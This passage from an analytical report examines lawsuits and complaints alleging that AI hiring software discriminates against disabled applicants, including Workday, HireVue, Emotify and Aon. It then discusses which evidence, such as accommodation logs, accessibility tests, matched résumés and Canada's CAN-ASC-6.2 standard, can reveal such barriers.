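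Workday's comparison of the plaintiffs' declarations is weak evidence about the effect of a disputed feature. Workday points out that the declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched the feature on and at nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their declarations would describe rejections in either case. A better comparison would be disabled applicants' selection rates at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on.

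Mobley's rejections are not strong statistical evidence of discrimination by themselves. The plaintiffs say that Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers extended more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each of 100 independent applications had that chance of an offer, the probability that all would be rejected is about 1 in 2,700. But for competitive jobs where only 2% of applications succeed, the probability is 13%. The speed of the rejections is more informative because it suggests that nobody read the applications closely. However, a simple filter set by the employer could also reject someone within hours.

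Matched applications could help establish causation without any data on real applicants. If the court gave the plaintiffs access to the software, an expert could run pairs of résumés, identical except for a year of medical leave, through the disputed features and compare the scores. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027.

Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, alleges that Eightfold profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure, which raises questions under consumer-reporting law. Mills reports no ruling on the claim. If it succeeds, applicants might be able to see their files and correct errors, such as a period of treatment that the software recorded as unexplained unemployment.

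### Complaints about an interview and a test

In March 2025 the ACLU and other groups filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which sells a video-interview platform. Public Justice announced it for the groups in *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025). The complaint concerns a deaf and Indigenous customer service employee at Intuit who applied for a promotion. According to HR Dive, she allegedly asked for human-generated captions to follow the interview's instructions and questions, and Intuit refused. Intuit then rejected her, citing her communication style.

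The National Law Review adds that some of the platform's audio allegedly had no subtitles and that she received AI-generated feedback advising her to "practice active listening". HireVue's chief executive called the complaint meritless and said that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment in this interview. Intuit also denied the allegations.

The dispute over whether AI scored the interview matters to the claim that the software works worse for deaf and non-white speakers, but much less to the claim about captions. If the candidate needed captions and Intuit could have provided them without undue hardship, refusing them could violate the ADA even if a person made every decision. Monitoring promotion outcomes would have recorded only one unsuccessful candidate, while a log of accommodation requests would have shown the problem before the interview.

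The ACLU's October 2026 complaint to California's civil rights agency concerns Emotify, which Criteria Corporation sells as a measure of emotional intelligence. Applicants match faces to descriptions of emotions, a task the ACLU argues closely resembles clinical tests for autism. The complaint argues that the test may unfairly exclude qualified autistic applicants and, separately, that it may be a medical examination, which employers are not allowed to give before a conditional offer.

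The two arguments need different evidence. Pass rates for autistic and other applicants would help assess the first, ideally along with evidence on whether reading faces in photographs predicts job performance. The second depends on what the test asks and what it can reveal, so equal pass rates would not answer it. A psychologist could compare Emotify with diagnostic tests without any applicants' scores.

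These are still allegations. The European ban on inferring emotions would probably not cover Emotify, because the test asks applicants to identify other people's emotions and does not try to infer the applicants' own.

The ACLU had earlier complained to the Federal Trade Commission about Aon's hiring assessments, alleging that Aon markets them as reducing bias when they add to discrimination against disabled people and people of colour. This kind of complaint targets the vendor's marketing, which an agency can check against the product itself. It may therefore help where applicants never learn which product was used to reject them.

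Accounts like these can establish that a barrier exists and describe it in detail, but they cannot show how common it is. People who complain are unlikely to be typical of those affected, and advocacy groups choose cases that illustrate a wider problem. A lack of complaints does not show that barriers are rare, either. Claims Journal reports that lawsuits may be scarce partly because applicants do not know when employers use AI.

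### What to record besides selection rates

Some barriers lower a group's selection rate enough for a monitor to notice, but many require other evidence.

| Problem | Would selection rates reveal it? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A scoring model marks down gaps in employment | Possibly, if many affected applicants disclose a disability | Matched applications with and without a gap |
| A test does not work with a screen reader | Only if the monitor counts people who give up | Accessibility testing; completion rates for each screen |
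| An employer refuses captions or extra time | Rarely | Accommodation log |
| A game resembles a diagnostic test | No | Expert review of the questions |
| A score assumes standard working conditions | Rarely | Appeal and reassessment |
| Recruiters mark down people who ask for adjustments | Only with many requests | Log linked to later decisions |

An accommodation log should record when each person asked, what they asked for, who received the request, what the employer provided and whether the person finished the process. The ADA requires employers to keep medical information from such requests confidential and separate from personnel files, so recruiters should not have access to the log. The person running the monitor, however, needs to link it to outcomes.

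If a hiring process has had 200 applicants and logged no accommodation requests, it has probably failed to tell people how to ask or made them afraid to. Even if only 2% of applicants need an accommodation, the chance that none of the 200 needs one is under 2%. The Department of Justice suggests telling applicants what technology the employer uses and how it will evaluate them, so that they can judge whether they need an accommodation.

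Delays are another sign. If staff take 12 days to answer a request and the online test closes after seven, the employer has in effect refused it. Employers should also compare their own log with the vendor's, because a request that reached only the vendor may still be the employer's responsibility.

Accessibility tests need far fewer people than a comparison of selection rates. One tester can establish that a button does not respond to a keyboard, and that fault will affect everyone who cannot use a mouse. The tests should cover the whole process, including the login, the timer and the video player, and staff should repeat them after every update. Testing will still miss some barriers, such as a game that works with a screen reader but allows too little time for someone who listens to the instructions.

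An appeal should offer a different assessment, since running the same file through the same software will usually produce the same result. If eight of ten people who appeal do well on an alternative test, the employer has good reason to doubt the original test. But the employer cannot conclude that the original test was wrong about 80% of rejected disabled applicants, because those with the strongest cases are more likely to appeal.

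An employer should act on a single confirmed barrier without waiting for an alert threshold, because calculating an impact ratio first would only delay the repair. If a deaf applicant reports missing captions and staff confirm the fault, the employer should pause that interview, offer another format and contact earlier applicants who may have had the same problem.

### Canada's alternative

Canada's national standard for accessible and equitable AI, CAN-ASC-6.2, puts more weight on this kind of evidence. Developed by Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, it calls for disabled people to take part throughout a system's life, from planning and purchase to testing and review. Under the standard, organisations should also offer equivalent alternatives to AI decisions, provide ways to complain and appeal, and be ready to stop using a system that causes harm.

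The standard also addresses statistical discrimination, which occurs when systems that learn from majority patterns fail people who don't fit those patterns. This is close to Treviranus's objection that people far from the average are treated as insignificant in group statistics. For someone whose combination of impairments is unique among the applicants, the Canadian approach offers more than any selection-rate test could. It would also suit regional placement offices with only a few clients in each disability category.

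The standard has two weaknesses as a replacement for monitoring. It is voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes it binding, and an organisation could set up committees and complaint forms without making its software any fairer. A numerical target is easy to manipulate, but outsiders can at least check the number.

The second weakness is that complaints depend on someone noticing a problem. In the résumé experiment by Wang and colleagues, language models reduced disabled candidates' odds of selection by an average of 6%. No applicant could detect such a penalty from her own rejection, and she might have had no trouble with the application form. An organisation that followed the Canadian standard would still need matched applications to find the penalty before release, or pooled records from many employers to find it afterwards.
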